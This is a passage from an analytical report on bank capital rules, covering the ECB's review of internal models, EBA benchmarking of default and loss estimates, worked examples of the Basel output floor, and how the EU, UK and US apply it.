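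Testing each trading desk separately lets a supervisor reject a model for one desk without rejecting it for the whole bank. Nobody yet knows whether the tests reduce the variation in European banks' results, because the EBA (2026) still describes the new trading rules as forthcoming. Many banks plan to stop using their own trading models when the rules take effect, which would remove the variation without improving any model.

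### The European Central Bank's inspections

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. From 2016 to 2021, it reviewed the models these banks used to set their capital requirements. According to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. They examined almost every trading model. There were too many loan models to examine them all, so the ECB chose those that covered the most lending or seemed to perform worst.

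The inspection teams all requested standard data sets and used the same checks. For loans, they looked at how a bank counted defaults, sorted borrowers into grades, and used past defaults and losses to estimate probability of default (PD) and loss given default (LGD). They also checked the quality of the data and interviewed staff. Other experts then compared the draft reports so that the same fault would be rated equally serious at every bank.

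The review produced more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them of high or very high severity. For household and small-business loans, 95% of the investigations that covered LGD led to at least one severe finding about it, compared with 67% of those that covered PD. The ECB cautions that some findings reflected unclear rules or different national interpretations of them.

Many of the faults were technical. The ECB gives the example of a growing bank with 500 borrowers and 25 defaults in its first year, and 2,400 borrowers and 55 defaults in its seventh. The rules require the bank to average the seven annual default rates, which gives 3.1%. Several banks had instead divided total defaults by total borrowers across all the years, which gives 2.7% in this example. That method gives more weight to the later years, when the bank had more borrowers and a lower default rate. With an LGD of 45% and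 a maturity of 2.5 years, the mistake lowers the risk weight from about 129% to 125%.

The choice of years could matter more. In another of the ECB's examples, the average default rate is 1.6% over 2005–2017 but 0.8% over 2013–2017, a period that leaves out the financial crisis. With the same LGD and maturity, using the shorter period lowers the risk weight from about 108% to 85%. A bank in this position had to justify its choice or change it. The ECB also made other banks correct default rates that counted customers with no loan or credit line, who could hardly default.

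Banks often had more than a year to repair a model. If the fault made the capital requirement too low, the ECB restricted the model in the meantime. Of its 253 decisions, 74% contained at least one restriction. Sometimes it trusted a bank's LGDs for companies or other banks so little that it required them to be at least the foundation values, which were then 45% for ordinary unsecured loans. In a few cases it also doubted the PDs and required at least as much capital as under the standardised approach.

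### What the inspections achieved

The ECB estimated that the restrictions and the model changes it approved would add about €275 billion to banks' risk-weighted assets (RWA), an increase of 12% for the models it had investigated. The average bank's ratio of common equity to RWA would fall by 0.71 percentage points. This estimate of the immediate effect leaves out improvements banks made before the inspections, and the restrictions end once a bank has repaired its model, so the lasting effect could be larger or smaller.

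The ECB simulated the effect of its measures on LGDs for large companies and financial firms to test whether banks' estimates moved closer together, which a rise in RWA alone does not show. The differences between banks shrank considerably, especially for unsecured loans. Much of this was automatic, because when the ECB sets a 45% minimum at several banks whose estimates were lower, they all end up at 45%. This makes their capital requirements easier to compare but adds no information about how much they would lose if borrowers defaulted.

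The inspections added much less capital for trading models, where RWA rose by €11 billion according to Risk.net's *ECB’s Trim found 900 flaws with 31 banks’ market risk models*. The ECB also began to set each bank's VaR multiplier by a common method, based on the number and severity of the bank's uncorrected faults. This reduces the variation that comes from supervisors treating similar models differently. The multiplier rose at half of the 30 banks and fell or stayed the same at the rest.

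Inspections on this scale are expensive. Even before the review began, the ECB and national supervisors had too few inspectors to handle banks' routine requests to approve new or changed models. They relied heavily on outside consultants, whose contracts barred them from related work for a time afterwards.

### How far loan models have converged

The EBA's annual benchmarking shows whether banks' estimates have moved closer together since these efforts began. Its June 2026 report covers 40 banks' PDs for companies from 2015 to 2025. The range of average PDs, excluding the most extreme banks, narrowed from 3.5 percentage points to 2.5. The middle half of the banks did not move closer together, so most of the convergence came from outliers, as one would expect if supervisors concentrated on the most unusual models.

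PDs also converged for loans to banks and loans secured on property, but LGDs for companies hardly changed in how much they varied. The EBA thinks the work of regulators and supervisors may explain the general fall in PD variation, but its figures cannot separate the effect of that work from the effect of changes in the banks' customers. The EBA excluded banks whose average estimates jumped from one quarter to the next. That may have removed some banks that had just replaced a faulty model, so the figures could miss part of the effect of the repairs.

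These ranges measure all variation, including real differences in risk. The EBA has no comparable series for the unexplained part alone, so nobody can say how much that part has fallen since the first rounds. To check how much of today's variation reflects differences in risk, the EBA sorted banks into four groups by their average default rate over ten years. Banks with higher default rates generally had higher PDs, as they should, but PDs varied so widely within each group that the groups overlapped. The EBA concluded that differences in default rates could not justify all the variation. It plans to investigate other causes, such as safety margins and the number of years of data banks use.

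The size of companies' loans relative to their collateral explained only 15% of the variation in banks' average LGDs. Even among banks with relatively well-secured loans, average LGDs ranged from 10% to 40%. Differences in national insolvency laws probably explain some of the remaining variation.

National supervisors also reviewed individual estimates at 87 banks and judged almost half of the estimates adequate. In several types of lending, they found 10% to 13% too low without good reason, while unjustified overestimates rarely exceeded 5%. EU law requires supervisors to look for underestimates in particular, which may account for some of the imbalance, but the remaining errors still mostly reduce capital requirements.

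### Was repairing the models enough?

How well these repairs worked is now part of a dispute over the output floor, which limits how far models can lower a bank's total RWA. *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* (Alexander, December 2026) reports the view of a deputy head of France's banking supervisor, the ACPR, that the ECB's review and the repair of loan models had already tackled RWA variability. *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* (Wilkes, October 2026) reports that supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands were resisting France's campaign to change the floor.

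Arnal and Lannoo take the opposite view. They argue that material variation persisted even after the ECB's intensive review, so supervisors need a limit on total RWA as well as inspections. The Basel Committee studies they describe date from 2013 and 2016, before the review could have had much effect, so those studies cannot show how much variation remained after it. The EBA's 2026 report is better evidence, and it supports Arnal and Lannoo's conclusion.

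The French official is right that supervisors have done a great deal. The ECB added billions to RWA, and the most unusual PDs have moved closer to the rest. But banks should have completed most of the repairs to their models by January 2022, and in September 2025 some were still using models that did not fully comply with the EBA's guidelines. Supervisors in several countries did not expect the last repairs until 2026. Unjustifiably low estimates are also still common in some types of lending, so it is too early to say that the repairs have solved the problem.

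In its 2021 report on the review, the ECB described the repairs and the Basel reforms as complementary safeguards. In an opinion on the EU's draft law, the ECB (2022) called for full and faithful implementation of the reforms because they addressed important shortcomings in the existing framework.

The EBA's next few reports will provide a better test of whether faulty models cause most of the remaining disagreement. If they do, the disagreement should shrink once supervisors have approved the last repairs. Any disagreement that remains among compliant models must come from real differences in risk, scarce data or choices that the rules still allow, and further repairs of the same kind would not remove it.

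## How the output floor works and where it fails

The output floor limits how far all of a bank's models together can lower its risk-weighted assets (RWA). Supervisors must find a model's fault before they can repair it, but the floor applies whether low RWA result from safe assets, scarce data or deliberate underestimation.

### The calculation

A bank calculates its total RWA twice. One total uses the methods that its supervisor has approved, usually models for some assets and rulebook weights for the rest. The other uses only the standardised approaches. The final figure is the larger of two amounts:

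Final RWA = max(modelled total, 72.5% × standardised total)

The floor binds, raising the bank's RWA, when its models have cut the total by more than 27.5%. The ordinary capital ratios and buffers then apply to the final figure.

Arnal and Lannoo work through the Basel Committee's own example, shown here in billions of euros.

| Method | Credit | Market | Operational | All risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
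| With the bank's approved models | 62 | 2 | 12 | 76 |
| With standardised approaches only | 124 | 4 | 12 | 140 |
| 72.5% of the line above | 89.9 | 2.9 | 8.7 | 101.5 |

This bank, Bank C, must report RWA of €101.5 billion instead of €76 billion. At the 8% minimum, this raises the capital it needs from €6.08 billion to €8.12 billion, which is still less than the €11.2 billion it would need without models.

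Now suppose Bank D also has a standardised total of €140 billion, but its models give €110 billion.

| | Bank C | Bank D | How much higher Bank D is |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWA without the floor | €76bn | €110bn | 45% |
| RWA with the floor | €101.5bn | €110bn | 8% |
| Minimum capital with the floor | €8.12bn | €8.80bn | 8% |

If the two banks hold identical assets, the floor has removed most of the difference between their requirements. The remaining €8.5 billion difference in RWA comes entirely from differences between models. The gap can be wider, because a bank that uses only rulebook weights would report €140 billion for the same assets, 38% more than Bank C.

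With the floor in place, Bank C could halve its estimates of the probability of default (PD) and its capital requirement would stay the same, so the capital rules no longer reward it for lower estimates. The floor also makes Bank C's requirement steadier in a recession, because its modelled total could rise by a third as borrowers weakened before it passed €101.5 billion and increased the requirement.

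### From the 1988 rules to 72.5%

Basel II already had a floor tied to the 1988 accord. After the first years, a bank using models had to hold at least 80% of the capital the 1988 rules would have required. The Committee meant the floor to be temporary but kept it after the financial crisis.

Countries applied the old floor unevenly, partly because they interpreted the requirement differently. Many had also stopped using the 1988 rules, so their banks had little reason to maintain a second set of calculations based on them. The 1988 weights were also a crude benchmark. The 2017 reforms replaced the old floor with one based on the revised standardised approaches, which JD Supra, a publisher of law firms' briefings, describes as more robust and more sensitive to risk.

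In its March 2016 proposal on credit risk, the Committee considered a floor between 60% and 90%. American officials wanted a high floor. German and French officials resisted, because their banks relied on models for large portfolios of home loans and company loans and stood to lose most. The Committee's oversight body postponed a meeting planned for January 2017 because members could not agree. By late 2017 the debate had narrowed to figures between 70% and 75%, and in December the members settled on 72.5%. Arnal and Lannoo write that the EU was among those that pushed hardest for a credible backstop, which is hard to reconcile with the resistance to a high floor from Germany and France, its two largest members.

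The 99.9% in the formula for loans represents a bank failing once in a thousand years, but the 72.5% in the output floor doesn't represent any failure rate. Bank C's final RWA would have been €98 billion with a 70% floor and €105 billion with a 75% floor, and no evidence about defaults could show which floor is right.

After a delay for the Covid-19 pandemic, the Committee's timetable raised the floor in stages from 50% in 2023 to 72.5% in 2028. A 50% floor would not have affected Bank C, because half of €140 billion is €70 billion, less than its modelled €76 billion. During the transition, countries could also cap the increase in a bank's RWA at 25%, which would have kept Bank C at €95 billion in 2027 instead of €98 billion. According to the Basel Committee, the floor was in effect in around 80% of member jurisdictions by the end of September 2025, though timetables and exemptions differ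 between countries.

### The leverage ratio as a second backstop

The leverage ratio divides a bank's Tier 1 capital (common equity plus some other securities that absorb losses) by its total exposures, without risk weights. The minimum is 3%. The Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026) lists higher requirements, from 3.5% to 4.25%, for the banks whose failure would do the most damage to the world's financial system.

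The leverage ratio does not depend on a bank's estimates of PD or loss given default (LGD). Bank A and Bank B, the two lenders that disagreed about the same company, each had €8 billion of capital. Based on their own estimates, Bank A could lend €337 billion and Bank B €916 billion. If all their capital is Tier 1, the leverage ratio limits both to €267 billion. If the rulebook weight for their loans is 100%, the output floor limits both to €138 billion.

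For safe assets, the leverage ratio is often a tighter limit than the output floor. Tier 1 capital must be at least 8.5% of RWA, including the capital conservation buffer, so the 3% leverage ratio requires more capital from any bank whose average risk weight is below about 35%. For a lender with €100 billion of home loans, the leverage ratio requires €3 billion of Tier 1 capital, compared with about €1.28 billion at a model risk weight of 15% and €2.55 billion at the rulebook weight of 30%.

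| Rule | Tier 1 capital required |
|---|---|
| Model weight of 15% | €1.28bn |
| Output floor (72.5% of 30%) | €1.85bn |
| Leverage ratio of 3% | €3.00bn |

This lender needs €3 billion whatever its model shows, with or without the output floor. It could switch from home loans to riskier business without needing more capital, until its risk-based requirement reached €3 billion. Unlike the leverage ratio, the output floor distinguishes between home loans and company loans, which is why the Committee uses both.

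### How many banks the floor affects

At the end of 2025, when the floor stood at 50% in the EU and its close partner countries, it was binding on only two banks there. The EBA's *The European banking sector enters period of geopolitical uncertainty* (2026) projects that it will bind 33 once it reaches 72.5% and temporary exemptions end. On average, banks' minimum Tier 1 capital would rise by 4.7%, and the average ratio of common equity to RWA would fall from 16.3% to about 15.3%.

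Most banks have enough capital to absorb this. If their balance sheets stayed the same, the total shortfall would be €12.7 billion, about 0.12% of the banks' RWA. The true effect of the full floor is probably larger, because the supervisory data did not yet capture the temporary exemptions for loans and the projection therefore leaves out the effect of ending them. A later EBA dashboard, covering 129 banks in the second quarter of 2026, shows a larger impact from the floor than previous editions did and an average common equity ratio of 15.1%.

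Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, reported a bigger effect, an average rise in RWA of 8% by 2033. *Full output floor would cut average CET1 ratio by 70bp*, an article on the EBA's stress test of 64 banks, reports that a full floor would also have lowered their common equity ratios by an average of 0.7 percentage points in the severe scenario. A bank's modelled RWA should rise towards the floor in a recession, but at many banks it evidently stayed below it.

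Using June 2025 data from 150 banks worldwide, the Basel Committee found that the final Basel rules as a whole would raise minimum Tier 1 capital by 1.7% at large international banks, mainly because of changes to market risk. At other banks, the floor is the main cause and would add 3.6% to requirements, but the overall increase would be only 0.8%, largely because the leverage ratio already required some of that capital. These figures cover only the remaining increase, since banks in several countries had already adopted parts of the reforms.

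The Committee's report does not count the banks that the floor binds. Risk.net's *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* gives an older estimate, based on the Committee's data, that the floor would bind 24% of banks in 2028, compared with 6% at the end of 2021. *Revised Basel output floor to bind 41% of European banks* gives a still earlier estimate of 41% in Europe, 6% in the Americas and 34% in the rest of the world. US law already limited how far models could lower a bank's capital requirement, so American banks had smaller reductions for the floor to reverse.

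### Errors that the floor cannot reach

When the floor does not bind, a bank still has an incentive to underestimate risk. Bank D can cut its modelled total by another €8.5 billion before the floor binds, which would reduce its capital requirement by €680 million. The EBA projects that the floor will not bind for most European banks, so they could also gain from lower estimates.

The floor also doesn't correct a result that is too high. If Bank D's assets justify RWA of only €90 billion, its model has overstated their risk and it holds more capital than it should. The floor can also hide differences in risk between banks. Suppose Bank E has the same standardised total as Bank C, but riskier borrowers and a modelled total of €95 billion. Both banks report €101.5 billion, and an investor who looks only at their final ratios can't tell that Bank E is riskier. Bruno and colleagues found that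 risk weights from internal models carried information about the volatility of banks' assets, and the floor removes part of that information from the headline figure.

The floor applies to a bank's total RWA, so a surplus in one type of risk can offset a shortfall in another. In the Committee's example, operational-risk RWA is €12 billion under both methods, €3.3 billion more than 72.5% of the standardised amount. This surplus offsets part of the shortfall in credit risk. If the floor applied to each type of risk separately, Bank C's RWA would be €104.8 billion.

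The effect can be much larger at a bank with a mix of businesses. Suppose a bank has a standardised total of €140 billion and uses rulebook weights for €70 billion of it. Its models can reduce the other €70 billion to €31.5 billion, or 45% of the rulebook amount, before the total falls below the floor of €101.5 billion. A specialist that models all its loans can go no lower than 72.5%. The same loan may therefore need more capital at a specialist than at a diversified bank, even if both use the same model.

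A floor on each portfolio would close this gap, but it would override the models far more often. A bank whose models gave high results for some loans and low ones for others would have to use the higher of the model result and the floor for each portfolio. A floor on the total lets these differences cancel out, which is sensible if they are honest errors but less so if the bank's optimistic estimates are concentrated in one portfolio.

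### When safe loans cost as much as risky ones

Once the floor binds, each additional loan adds 72.5% of its standardised weight to the bank's final RWA, so the bank's own estimate doesn't affect how much capital the loan needs. The table compares how much two loans to unrated companies add to RWA, assuming a maturity of 2.5 years and an LGD of 40%.

| Borrower | Where models set the total | Where the floor sets the total |
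|---|---|---|
| Very safe company, PD of 0.05% | 17.5% of the loan | 72.5% of the loan |
| Riskier company, PD of 2% | 102.1% of the loan | 72.5% of the loan |

The safe loan needs about four times as much capital as it would under the model, and the riskier one needs almost 30% less. Since the riskier company pays more interest, it becomes the more attractive customer, a fault the 1988 accord also had.

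Riskier loans raise the modelled total faster than they raise the floor, so the distortion ends when a bank has made enough of them for the modelled total to exceed the floor again. This would take a lot of lending. Bank C could lend about €86 billion to companies with a PD of 2% before that happened. A bank may also set its interest rates by its own estimates and treat the floor as a cost for the whole group. It would then keep lending to safe companies, though at a lower return on its capital.

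The floor gives little protection where the rulebook weight is too low, because it requires only 72.5% of the rulebook figure. The weights for highly rated mortgage securities were too low in the years before 2008. The weights for home loans may also be inaccurate, because they depend on loan size relative to property value, which had no strong link to banks' losses in the Committee's 2016 study. A mistake in the rulebook also affects every bank at the floor, whereas banks with independent models might have made different mistakes.

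### A floor built from the banks' own estimates

A floor reduces disagreement only if the banks agree on the benchmark. Suppose Bank C could use its own estimates to calculate the standardised total and arrived at €100 billion instead of €140 billion. Its floor would drop to €72.5 billion, below its modelled total of €76 billion, so it would no longer bind.

Something similar happened in the 2013 trading-book test with correlation portfolios, which contain hedged slices of credit risk on pools of companies. The rules set a minimum for the charge from each bank's model, equal to 8% of a "standardised" charge. All ten banks calculated the standardised charge with a formula written by supervisors, but the inputs included each bank's own estimates of default probability and loss given default. The Basel Committee found that the standardised charge varied more from bank to bank than any of the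 other three measures it tested, including the modelled charge that the minimum was supposed to limit.

The banks reached the minimum in only four of the test's 68 cases, but four of the ten banks reported that it was binding on the correlation positions they actually held. Those four banks' capital requirements for these positions depended on the least consistent figure in the exercise. The Committee concluded that floors may not reduce variation if they use modelled inputs. By then it had proposed ending the use of models for these positions and writing a new standardised approach.

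The output floor avoids the worst of this because the rulebook sets the weights in its benchmark. But banks still supply some inputs, such as how sensitive their trading positions are to market prices, so the benchmark differs between banks. In the EBA's 2025 exercise, results under the standardised approach for trading still varied, though much less than results from banks' own models.

An EU exemption makes the floor depend more directly on banks' own PDs. Arnal and Lannoo explain that, until the end of 2032, a bank may use a 65% weight for certain unrated companies when it calculates the floor, if its own PD for the company is no higher than 0.5%. If one bank estimates a PD of 0.4% and another estimates 0.6% for the same company, a loan to that company adds 47% of its value to the floor at the first bank and 72.5% at the second. A bank that would gain from a lower floor again has a reason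 to prefer the lower estimate.

### The banks' objections

The European Banking Federation argues that the floor, the leverage ratio, the risk-based requirements and supervisors' extra demands do not fit together well. It wants the floor to be more risk-sensitive and, as a lower priority, to be set below 72.5%. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents investment banks and other market firms, wants the EU to make its temporary exemptions for unrated companies and low-risk home loans a permanent part of the standardised approach.

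A more risk-sensitive rulebook would reduce the penalty on sound companies that have no credit rating, and it would help small banks that have no models. The benchmark would remain independent of the banks if the rulebook identified sound companies by facts that an outsider can check, such as their debts and profits. If it used each bank's own estimate of the probability of default (PD), the benchmark would lose that independence and the floor would be weaker.

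Banks also complain that supervisors make them hold capital twice for the same weakness. Suppose a supervisor distrusts Bank C's models and demands extra capital equal to 1% of its RWA. The extra capital is €760 million without the floor and €1,015 million with it, even though the models no longer affect the bank's RWA once the floor applies. Arnal and Lannoo accept that such overlaps can occur, and they want supervisors to review the extra demand instead of lowering the floor. Their remedy is better because a lower floor would also help banks whose supervisors had never asked for extra capital.

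Banks that use internal models must calculate their risk-weighted assets twice, because they cannot know whether the floor binds without working out the standardised total. Regulators can simplify the forms but cannot remove the second calculation. A bank at the floor may also see less reason to maintain expensive models that no longer affect its capital requirement. It still needs them to choose borrowers and set prices, but it has lost one of the incentives for good risk measurement that the Basel Committee offered in 2004.

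Arnal and Lannoo's case for keeping the floor rests partly on the financial crisis, when reported capital ratios concealed large risks. They cite Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that passed an EU stress test in July 2011 and needed a rescue within months. But much of Dexia's trouble came from government bonds and short-term borrowing, and the rulebook gives many government bonds very low weights too, so an output floor might have done little to expose the problem. The German loan records are better evidence for a limit on models, because they show loans defaulting far more often than banks had estimated.

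The most important objection is that higher requirements will reduce lending. Arnal and Lannoo reply that there is no evidence that capital requirements have held back euro area banks. Their source is the euro area central banks' response to an EU consultation, and they cite no study of lending. The EBA's small projected shortfall partly supports their reply, since most banks could meet the full floor with the capital they have. But an average is a poor guide to the 33 banks where the floor would bind, and a bank with enough capital may still cut back on loans that have become less profitable.

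Behn, Haselmann and Vig found a 9% rise in relative lending at German banks using internal models, which suggests that capital requirements influence lending. A floor that takes back some of the capital relief from internal models could therefore reduce lending at the banks it affects. Whether that would be a loss depends on which loans disappear. In Germany, some of the extra credit went to borrowers who were riskier than their estimated default probabilities implied. The floor would discourage those loans, but also loans to companies that are as safe as the model estimates, because it doesn't distinguish between the two.

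## How the EU, the UK and the United States apply the floor

National versions of the output floor differ from the one the Basel Committee agreed in 2017. The EU has adopted the floor with temporary exemptions, the UK will start applying it in January 2027, and the United States plans not to apply it.

### Grades without penalties

The Committee checks its members' rules through the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP). A team of experts from other members compares a country's rules with the Basel text, estimates how much each difference matters for the country's banks, and gives one of four grades:

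- Compliant: the rules meet all the minimum provisions, with no material differences.
- Largely compliant: the rules miss only minor provisions, with limited effects on financial stability or fair competition.
- Materially non-compliant: the rules miss key provisions, or the differences could have material effects.
- Non-compliant: the country has not adopted the standard, or the differences could have severe effects.

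In December 2014 the Basel Committee graded the United States largely compliant and the EU materially non-compliant. Of 14 parts of the EU's rules, eight were compliant and four largely compliant. The part on the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach was materially non-compliant. The part on counterparty risk, the risk that the other side of a derivative contract defaults, got the lowest grade. The EU had exempted banks' contracts with many companies, pension funds and governments from one of the capital charges for this risk.

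A bad grade carries no penalty. The Committee can publish it and other members can complain, but none of them can make the EU change its law. Publicity has some effect, because countries often correct smaller differences during an assessment to improve their grade. But the EU kept some of the larger ones, including a discount of about 24% on the capital requirement for loans to small companies, which the assessors had criticised. The European Commission's *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026) still refers to this support for small companies as part of the current rules.

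The 2014 grade predates the output floor, so it is not a verdict on how the EU applies it.

### Later starts and lower percentages

The EU began to apply the floor in January 2025, two years after the Committee's revised start date. The table compares the timetables and shows their effect on Bank C, which has risk-weighted assets (RWA) of €76 billion under its own models and €140 billion under the standardised approaches. It leaves out the optional cap on increases during the transition.

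| Year | Basel timetable | EU | UK | Bank C's RWA under Basel | In the EU | In the UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 60% | 50% | none | €84bn | €76bn | €76bn |
| 2026 | 65% | 55% | none | €91bn | €77bn | €76bn |
| 2027 | 70% | 60% | 60% | €98bn | €84bn | €84bn |
| 2028 | 72.5% | 65% | 65% | €101.5bn | €91bn | €91bn |
| 2029 | 72.5% | 70% | 70% | €101.5bn | €98bn | €98bn |
| 2030 | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% | €101.5bn | €101.5bn | €101.5bn |

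At the 8% minimum, an EU bank like Bank C will need €1.12 billion less capital in 2027 than it would under the Basel timetable. The difference will disappear by 2030 if neither the EU nor the UK changes its plans.

### Temporary relief in the EU

The EU's exemptions last longer than its phase-in. The 65% weight for safer unrated companies applies until the end of 2032, and member states may also allow lower weights for some home loans. Arnal and Lannoo point out that the law allows up to four more years after a review by the European Banking Authority, so some of the exemptions could last until the end of 2036.

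Such relief can matter as much as the headline percentage. Suppose €60 billion of Bank C's €140 billion standardised total comes from loans to unrated companies that qualify. At a 65% weight, these loans count for €39 billion, and the standardised total falls to €119 billion. The full floor falls from €101.5 billion to €86.3 billion, the same as a 61.6% floor under the ordinary weights.

Basel requires the floor only for a banking group as a whole, but the EU generally applies it to each bank within the group too. Suppose Bank D is a group on which the full floor does not bind, and it has a subsidiary that makes only home loans. The subsidiary's RWA is €20 billion under its models and €40 billion under the rulebook.

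At 72.5%, the subsidiary's own floor is €29 billion, so its RWA rise by €9 billion and it needs €720 million more capital. The group may already have this money, but it must keep it in the subsidiary. Arnal and Lannoo explain that a member state may exempt a subsidiary from its own floor if the parent is in the same country and applies the floor to the whole group. Subsidiaries in other countries have no general exemption.

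EU law is therefore looser than the Basel text on unrated companies and stricter on subsidiaries, and a single grade would hide this.

### The next EU reform

In 2026 the Commission brought forward a review of banks' competitiveness that EU law had scheduled for 2028. Its consultation asked whether to extend the temporary relief or make it permanent, whether to apply the floor only to whole groups, and whether to change its 72.5% level.

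In its communication of 17 July 2026, the Commission leaves these questions open but promises "clear proposals" on the floor and on the relief for unrated companies and home loans, as part of a package due in the first quarter of 2027. It will also consider whether a company should need an external rating to get a lower standardised weight. It warns that dropping this requirement could discourage companies from getting rated, which would leave banks and investors with less information.

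Banks have pressed hardest for permanent relief. The French Banking Federation asked for it in *Restoring Banking Competitiveness to Increase the EU's Financing Capacity* (2026), arguing that the floor raises requirements even for low-risk home loans and company loans. Walker (2026) compares reform options in *Rewriting the output floor* and finds that permanent relief would cut banks' requirements the most by 2033. Permanent relief would let the EU keep the 72.5% figure in its law while substantially weakening the floor. Arnal and Lannoo oppose it, arguing that it would turn an adjustment period into a permanently lower floor.

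Supervisors also remain divided. Wilkes reports that the French supervisor wants permanent changes, which the Dutch and Finnish supervisors resist. The Commission will therefore have to choose between their positions, even though they all apply the same rulebook.

### The UK's later start

The UK published its final rules in January 2026. They take effect in January 2027, and the floor reaches 72.5% in 2030. Banks have until January 2028 to start using the new internal models for trading positions.

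The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) had planned to start applying the floor in 2026. In January 2025 it postponed the start by a year, citing British growth and competitiveness as well as uncertainty about when the United States would act.

The PRA also departed from Basel on unrated companies, but differently from the EU. Its near-final rules of September 2024 let a bank with permission use a 65% weight for unrated companies it judges to be investment grade, meaning fairly unlikely to default, if it uses 135% for the others. An even split averages 100%, so the option lowers a bank's risk-weighted assets only if more than half of its lending to unrated companies is investment grade, and raises them if less than half is. The EU's relief, by contrast, lowers the weight for safe companies without raising it for riskier ones. The British option still relies on the bank's own judgement of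 each company.

### The American proposal

In March 2026 the Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators proposed new rules for the largest American banks. According to the Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting on March 19, 2026* (2026), the main proposal also covers banks with significant trading activity, and other banks may opt in. Banks would no longer use internal models to set capital for credit and operational risk, but they could still use them for market risk with a supervisor's approval. The proposal contains no general 72.5% floor.

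Most of the models that the floor restrains would disappear, so calling this the abolition of the floor would be misleading. The remaining models could bring the total below 72.5% of the standardised figure only at a bank with a very large trading business. The table compares Bank C, using Basel's figures, with an invented trading bank. It assumes that models halve the market-risk amount at both.

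| | Bank C | Trading bank |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised RWA for credit and operational risk | €136bn | €40bn |
| Standardised RWA for market risk | €4bn | €60bn |
| Standardised total | €140bn | €100bn |
| 72.5% of that total | €101.5bn | €72.5bn |
| Total with a model for market risk only | €138bn | €70bn |

If a model reduced market-risk RWA to zero, Bank C would still be above the floor, while the trading bank would be €2.5 billion below it. In the American design, a floor could bind only where market risk makes up more than 27.5% of the standardised total.

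American banks also face stricter limits on models under the existing US rules. The largest banks must calculate their requirements both with models and with standardised weights, and satisfy both. Arnal and Lannoo cite a European Central Bank (ECB) analysis, which estimated that the largest EU banks would face higher requirements under those rules than under the EU's. They add that the ECB published few details of its method.

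Dropping the models still leaves some room for banks' own judgement. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), staff explain that capital for company loans would depend partly on "bank assessments of corporate credit risk". Under the Basel option for countries that do not use external ratings, a company gets a 65% weight if the bank judges it investment grade and 100% if not. Two banks that disagree about a company could therefore assign it weights that differ by a factor of 1.5. That is less than the factor of 2.7 between Bank A and Bank B, whose models disagreed about the same loan.

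### When the rulebook figure becomes a cap

The American proposal is weakest on market risk. Arnal and Lannoo report that in some cases a bank could, with its supervisor's approval, use the standardised figure when it is lower than the model's result. In those cases the standardised figure would be a maximum instead of a minimum.

Suppose two banks hold the same trading positions, for which the rulebook gives RWA of €10 billion. One bank's model gives €6 billion and the other's gives €14 billion. For simplicity, the floor here applies only to these positions.

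| Rule | First bank | Second bank | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | €6bn | €14bn | 2.3 |
| Floor at 72.5% of the rulebook figure | €7.25bn | €14bn | 1.9 |
| Cap at the rulebook figure | €6bn | €10bn | 1.7 |

The cap narrows the gap between the two banks more than the floor does, but only by lowering the more cautious result. If the rulebook figure of €10 billion is right for each bank, the models' errors cancel out and the banks together have the correct €20 billion. With the cap they have only €16 billion, because it removes only the overestimate. The narrower gap would still look like an improvement in a hypothetical portfolio exercise.

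One argument for the cap is that it lets a bank keep its model for managing its risks. Basel does not require any bank to use a model, so without a cap, a bank whose model gives high results can drop it and use the standardised approach. But a bank that drops its model also loses the benefit when the model's result is low. With a cap, it could use whichever figure was lower at the time.

Trading banks might gain in other ways too. Arnal and Lannoo note that the complex market-risk rules would apply in the United States only to banks with at least $5 billion of trading activity, while the EU threshold is €50 million. Requirements for some derivatives might also fall. But Federal Reserve staff expected the proposal to raise capital requirements for market risk overall, and changes to the annual stress tests to roughly offset the increase.

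Staff estimated that the March proposals together would reduce common equity requirements for the largest banks by 2.4%, or by 4.8% including the stress-test changes. They expected an immaterial increase in the chance of bank failures and crises. These estimates include the effect of a lower surcharge for the banks whose failure would do the most damage, so they do not isolate the effect of leaving out the output floor.

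US regulators had not issued a final rule by 6 December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). The Board has scheduled the vote for 10 December, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed 2026).

### How one delay justified the next

The EU and the UK both waited for the United States. The Commission postponed the new trading-book rules to January 2027 "pending implementation elsewhere", and the PRA postponed its whole package partly because of uncertainty about the American rules. The American proposal of March 2026 rejected the floor, which gave opponents of the EU's floor a new argument. In May, Wilkes (2026) wrote in *Europe's next chore* that the rejection left the EU with difficult decisions.

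In June the Commission adopted a measure to soften the trading-book rules until the end of 2029, subject to scrutiny by the European Parliament and the member states. In a July communication, it cited countries that were "removing the output floor altogether", but did not mention that the United States also planned to remove most of the models the floor is meant to limit.

The United States and the EU could each cite the other's adjustments to Basel to justify their own. At the March meeting, Bowman asked whether the United States could depart from Basel and still implement it. Staff replied that other jurisdictions also adjusted international standards when they adopted them.

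Some banks and governments already wanted relief before the American proposal. German and French officials had opposed a high floor in 2016, and Denmark (2022) had asked for permanent relief for property loans and unrated companies while the EU was still negotiating its law. When other countries departed from the Basel rules, it became easier to argue for such relief.

Arnal and Lannoo think the EU should keep the floor partly because the EU would lose its standing to demand faithful implementation from others if it weakened the floor. There is only limited evidence for this argument. The EU began applying the floor in 2025, but the United States still proposed a year later to leave it out of its own rules. The EU had also kept its discount for small companies despite its 2014 grade. Their argument that the floor makes EU banks' capital ratios more comparable is stronger, because it holds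 whatever the United States does.

For trading, where banks compete directly across borders, Arnal and Lannoo accept temporary relief that depends on what the United States and the UK do. Temporary relief is easier to reverse than a permanent change to the floor, but only if the EU lets it expire.

### The case for national differences

A uniform rule can affect countries very differently. The Commission notes that most EU companies have no external rating because they borrow from banks instead of issuing bonds. The ordinary rulebook weight for these companies is 100%, however sound they are. The EU also applies international standards to all its banks, which number more than 4,500, whereas the main American proposal is mandatory only for the largest banks and those with significant trading.

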